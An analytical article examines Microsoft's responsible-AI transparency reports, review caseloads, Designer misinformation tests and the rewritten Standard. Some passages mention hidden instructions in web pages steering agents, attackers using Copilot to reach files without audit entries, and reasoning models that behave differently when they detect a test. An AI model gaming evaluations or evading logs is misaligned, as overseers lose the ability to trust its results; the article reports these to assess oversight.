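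The reviewers also learned about a new kind of harm from those cases. A chatbot that answers questions about workplace benefits might also answer a question about a colleague's performance, although it has no information on that, and say something false but plausible about them. The reviewers' remedies included limiting the questions a chatbot will answer and isolating private data.

Microsoft does not say how many of the 300 submissions its reviewers refused or changed, so the total does not show how demanding the reviews were. The Copilot for Security case is the main example of what a review achieves. Besides the changes already described, that team reworded messages in the product so that analysts would not rely on it too heavily, and refined its measures of grounding. Microsoft published no results from before and after those changes.

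### The NewsGuard test of Designer

The most useful figures in the report concern Microsoft Designer, which makes images from text. Microsoft worked with NewsGuard, whose journalists rate the reliability of news sources. NewsGuard tried to get Designer to illustrate prominent false stories about politics, international affairs and elections. Of the 275 images Designer created, 12% contained problematic content. Microsoft deserves credit for publishing a failure rate from an outside tester.

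Microsoft then improved Designer's prompt blocking, content filters and standing instructions. It reran the NewsGuard prompts that had produced problematic images and reported that only 3.6% of the new images were problematic.

This second result is much weaker evidence than a new test by NewsGuard would have been. Microsoft knew the prompts when it made the fixes, so it could have blocked those particular requests without making Designer better at refusing similar ones. Its own staff appear to have judged the new images. Chance would also have improved the result, because image generators produce different images each time. If each prompt produces a bad image half the time and testers rerun only the prompts that failed once, about half will pass on the second attempt even if nobody has changed anything.

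It is also unclear what the 3.6% is a percentage of. If Microsoft meant 3.6% of the original 275 images, about 10 remained problematic, so the fixes dealt with roughly 23 of the 33 known failures and left almost a third. If it meant 3.6% of the images from the rerun prompts alone, the fixes stopped nearly all the failures. The first reading is slightly more likely, since 10 out of 275 is 3.6% and no whole number out of 33 is. But Designer may have made several images from each prompt, so the second reading remains possible.

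Microsoft acknowledged that there was more to do and that measuring misleading images at scale was still an open research question. It announced a collaboration with researchers at Princeton on the problem.

Microsoft relies partly on labelling for images that get past the filters. By the end of 2023, Designer was automatically attaching Content Credentials, signed metadata that records when an image was made and that a Microsoft product made it. Anyone can check the record with a free online tool, and tampering with it leaves evidence. But an image can lose its metadata, so Microsoft recommended combining the credentials with other methods, such as invisible watermarks.

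## Later reports, the rewritten Standard and outside assessments, 2025 to 2026

Microsoft published its second Transparency Report on 20 June 2025, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft’s 2025 Responsible AI Report Shows Deeper Governance and Global Reach* (2025), and its third at the start of September 2026. In *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), Teresa Hutson, a corporate vice president at Microsoft, and Crampton said the company had invested in its tools, policies and practices "to move at the speed of AI innovation".

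### How the caseload grew

| Measure | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive-use cases | No total for 2024 | Over 450, July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Share of those cases involving generative AI | 77% | Not given |
| Generative AI cases sent for pre-release review | Over 1,300 in 2024 | Nearly 2,500, July 2025 to June 2026 |
| AI Red Team operations | 67 in 2024 | Over 100 in 2025 |
| Cases refused or delayed | Not given | Not given |

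Sensitive-use submissions since 2019 have now passed 1,900, up from just over 900 in the first report. If about 450 of the extra 1,000 arrived after June 2025, about 550 arrived in the 18 months before that, or roughly 370 a year. The yearly rate therefore rose from 300 in 2023 to about 370 and then 450. (These are estimates, because Microsoft rounds its totals.)

The number of pre-release reviews grew much faster. The latest figure, about ten cases per working day, is almost double the one for 2024. In 2024 Microsoft brought the Standard's requirements together in one internal workflow tool and had more employees help teams prepare for review. It has since automated part of the sorting. An employee answers a few factual questions about a product, and the system assigns the requirements that match the product's level of risk.

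This continues the centralisation that Bird argued for in 2024, though the 2026 report does not name her. The change should let experts spend more time on difficult cases. But a team that misunderstands a question could get the wrong requirements. Microsoft has added quality checks but does not say how often they find mistakes.

Microsoft also describes the 2,500 cases inconsistently. In one place they are cases that teams "submitted to receive guidance", and in another they are "releases" that Microsoft assessed. Teams can submit a product that is never released, so if all 2,500 cases were releases, the figure would exclude anything that the reviewers stopped.

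The figure for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps with some independence, has a similar problem. In its summary of risk management, Microsoft says that 30% of the 2,500 releases, or about 750, were related to agentic AI. In two other places, it says that more than 30% of the 450 sensitive-use cases, or about 135, were related to it. Both could be true, but the sensitive-use figure is better supported because it appears in the detailed account of those reviews, where Microsoft specifies that the cases involved agents that operate a computer, other agentic products or autonomy in office work.

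Nearly 30% of the sensitive-use cases were systems that Microsoft built for particular customers. Of those, nearly 21% were in healthcare and life sciences and 10% in financial services. Health and life sciences had also produced more cases than any other field in 2024.

### What Microsoft disclosed about failures

The most useful addition in 2026 is a breakdown of reported problems. The Microsoft Security Response Center received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. In about 40% of the cases, staff found no vulnerability or safety harm, or could not reproduce the problem. Another 21.3% involved information disclosure, and 13% involved what Microsoft calls "AI-derived harm". Microsoft warns that the data are noisy and show only general patterns.

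One case was a serious failure of record-keeping. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to reach files without leaving an entry in the main audit log. Companies rely on such logs to see who opened which files. Microsoft had a second set of records, searched more than 90 million log entries and found no evidence of harm to customers, then fixed the fault.

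Microsoft said in its 2025 report that every incident in 2024 involved someone trying to misuse a product or get around its security, and that none resulted from a malfunction or ordinary use. However, Microsoft's own experts decide which reports are serious enough to count as incidents, so a case in which a chatbot gave an ordinary user bad advice might never be counted.

The 2025 report also gives before-and-after results for some products. Phi-4 Multimodal, a small model that accepts speech, inferred sensitive attributes such as personality or region of origin in 27% of test prompts. Adding an instruction not to do so cut the rate to 0.4%. However, Microsoft released the model openly, so a developer who downloads it can leave the instruction out.

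Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiology report, went through a sensitive-use review. Microsoft required radiologists to review and approve every draft before it entered a patient's record. By the end of the public preview, they had accepted half the drafts unchanged and almost three-quarters with minor edits or none. The tool therefore seems useful, but acceptance rates don't measure accuracy, because a busy radiologist can accept a draft that contains a mistake. Microsoft tracked mismatches between the drafts and the radiologists' findings but did not publish an error rate.

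The main case studies in 2026 contain fewer results of this kind. For MAI-Image-2, which makes images from text, staff reviewed more than 2,000 pictures and found "a very small number" that might be harmful. For Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings, tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to attacks, but Microsoft does not say higher than what. The first report gave figures for Designer that readers could examine, although those figures had problems.

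### What the reports leave out

None of the three reports includes how many products the reviewers refused or delayed, or how often teams broke the Standard. Microsoft probably has some of this information, because an internal dashboard has tracked which teams use the workflow tool and which requirements they have completed since September 2024. A completion rate would be a better measure of compliance than the number of employees who finished a training course, which Microsoft does publish.

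Microsoft also does not say how many systems it had to alter or withdraw because of the EU's AI Act, which bans practices such as social scoring. It sent its engineering teams a questionnaire to find existing systems that might involve a banned practice, and experts followed up on the answers. It then added new restricted uses to its internal rules and changed its customer contracts.

Microsoft could publish how many of its 450 sensitive-use cases went ahead unchanged, how many went ahead with extra requirements and how many did not go ahead. There may be good reasons to keep individual refusals confidential, especially when a customer asked for the product, but yearly totals would not identify anyone.

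### Why Microsoft rebuilt the Standard

Version 2 set the same general requirements for many kinds of AI system. Microsoft added requirements for generative AI in 2023, then separate guidance on subjects such as memory, agents and systems that handle several media. By 2025 a team might have had to consult several documents to find out what applied to its product.

In *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), Microsoft said it wanted rules that could adapt to new technology, uses, risks and laws, and that fit more closely into engineers' ordinary work. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams contributed to the new version of the Standard, and Microsoft compared it with more than 100 enacted and proposed laws.

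Agents created a particular problem because an assessment of a single model may miss what happens when several models share tools, remember past conversations and act on a user's behalf. For instance, permission to send email carries little risk while an agent is confirming a lunch booking, but much more after it has read a confidential file or a web page containing hidden instructions.

### How the new Standard works

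The first step under the new Standard is to determine Microsoft's role. The Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for customers. The new Deployer Chapter covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft gives to its employees or offers to the public through its own websites and products.

The Developer Chapter then divides technology into three layers:

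- **Models**, such as MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose reasoning model.
- **Platform services**, such as Foundry Agent Service, which developers use to build and run agents.
- **Applications**, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, which people use directly.

Each layer can contribute to what an agent does, so agents do not have a layer of their own. Each layer has core requirements that always apply. The first is to "know" the technology, which means working out whether its capabilities or uses require further checks. If they do, additional requirements apply for specific scenarios, including agentic AI, advanced "frontier" models and sensitive interactions. Microsoft can therefore update its rules for agents without rewriting the rules for every AI system.

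Microsoft put Copilot Cowork through a sensitive-use review because of its agentic capabilities, although autonomy is not one of the three triggers for such a review. Reviewers may be reading the triggers broadly, since an agent with access to someone's email could cause many kinds of harm.

The team limited Cowork to files and tools that the user could already reach. The agent must also get approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. That exception is convenient but could weaken the safeguard, because a user who asks Cowork to "deal with these emails" may not expect every reply it sends.

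Under the Deployer Chapter, a team must read the original developer's documentation, assess how people will use the application, and record any remaining risks and its reasons for going ahead. It must also plan for incidents and tell users about the application's limits. Sensitive uses go to review, and restricted uses cannot proceed.

Microsoft illustrates responsible deployment with four of its own products, including GitHub Copilot and a human resources assistant, all of which fall under the Developer Chapter. It has yet to publish an example of the new chapter applied to someone else's AI, where it would know less about how the system was built and have less power to change it.

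### Is the new text public?

Microsoft has described the new Standard but does not appear to have published the full text. The 2025 report links to version 2, but the 2026 report has no link to the new one. The website for the 2026 report describes the new structure only briefly. Microsoft's AI principles page offers "The Microsoft Responsible AI Standard" without specifying the version.

This makes the new Standard harder to judge than version 2, which was public and required teams to test whether human overseers could interrupt a system in realistic conditions. Microsoft still lists the same six principles, but in its public descriptions of the new Standard it does not say whether that test remains or what happened to the three separate fairness goals. The Standard is separate from Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, which covers how the company's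 own models should behave.

### Humanlike chatbots and frontier risks

One set of scenario requirements, the Sensitive Interactions Policy, covers AI that holds open-ended conversations, remembers users and adapts to them over time. Teams must use techniques to prevent the AI from behaving as if it were human, and must set boundaries that help users avoid "emotional entanglement". The policy requires stronger protection for young people.

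Three years earlier, when CTech asked Bird about Sydney, her colleagues were still working out when humanlike behaviour goes too far. Microsoft now has a policy on the question but has not published where it sets the limit. That limit may be hard to set. In October 2024 the company introduced a voice for Copilot to make conversation feel more natural, and some of the features that do this could also encourage attachment.

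Another set of scenario requirements comes from the Frontier Governance Framework, Microsoft's policy on the most capable models. Microsoft published it in February 2025, building on voluntary commitments that it and 15 other organisations made in May 2024. The framework explains how Microsoft tracks capabilities that people could misuse to threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. If a model has such a capability, Microsoft must assess and reduce the risk before deployment. Following the Standard's requirements for frontier models should also satisfy the framework.

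Microsoft updated the framework in early 2026. The new version describes how the company tracks harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, and gives more detail on red teaming and outside evaluators. Microsoft lists the update among its advances in managing new risks, but also says the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". By that account, the update mainly disclosed more about existing practice.

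### Can Microsoft trust its automated tests?

All these rules depend on tests that detect what they are supposed to measure. In 2023 Bird described using GPT-4 to grade conversations for hate speech. By 2024 Microsoft was using a longer process in which one model plays a hostile user, a second is the product being tested, and a third labels the product's replies. Staff compare some labels with human judgements and then calculate how often harmful content appears.

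A grader can seem accurate and still give a misleading rate of harm, especially when harm is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 replies are harmful. The grader correctly flags seven of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the 990 harmless replies, or about 20. It would then flag about 27 replies as harmful, nearly three times the true number.

According to the 2026 report, Microsoft's own researchers found "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming measures and in the use of one AI system to judge another. They also found that reasoning models can change their behaviour when they detect a test, so good test results may not carry over to real use.

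Automated tests are still useful, but these findings are a good reason to publish how often graders agree with people and to keep checking products after release. In June 2026 Microsoft released ASSERT, an open-source tool that turns a written rule into test cases and can run them before launch and on a working agent. Outsiders can rerun its tests, so its results are easier to check than an internal score.

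### What outsiders have assessed

Microsoft has obtained certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. An independent auditor first certified Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat in early 2025. By the 2026 report, nine products were certified, including GitHub Copilot, Security Copilot and Copilot Health.

This is the closest thing in the reports to an outside audit. It covers whether Microsoft has suitable processes for managing AI and applies them to those products. Customers cannot learn from it how often a product gives harmful answers, and the certificates are not a public audit of company-wide compliance with the Responsible AI Standard.

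AILuminate, a safety test from the industry and research group MLCommons, grades a model on its replies to 24,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard. Other models decide which replies break the test's rules. Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE Instruct received "very good", the second-highest of five grades. The developers did not see the prompts in advance, which makes the result more credible than a company's test of its own model. Still, Microsoft staff belonged to the group that developed the benchmark, and the first version tested only written exchanges in English. The grade also applies to one small model and provides little evidence about Copilot, which uses other models and has its own safeguards.

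Microsoft has also brought in more outside testers. Over the year covered by the 2026 report, it worked with ten firms on general AI risks and red teaming, and with another eight firms and government institutes on severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It has testing agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. This is progress from 2024, when Microsoft said it was still building the capacity for this kind of testing. But Microsoft did not include the testers' findings in the report or say there whether any finding led it to delay a release.

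### Control after a sale

Some harms begin only after a customer has the product. Microsoft's contracts require business customers to use safeguards such as human oversight, and prohibit harmful uses. Customers who use Limited Access services, such as facial recognition, may later have to confirm that the information in their applications for access is still correct.

The clearest example of enforcement in these reports is Microsoft's action against an international criminal group. The group found customers' login details on public websites, used them to enter AI services, altered what the services could do and sold access to others. Microsoft cut off the group's access, went to court and seized a website the group relied on. In February 2025, it named four of the group's main developers.

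That was a strong response, but the case was easy in one respect because the group had no right to use the accounts. It is harder for Microsoft to act against a paying customer who passes the application process and later uses a service for something else. The 2025 and 2026 reports give no figures for how many customers Microsoft has investigated, suspended or refused.
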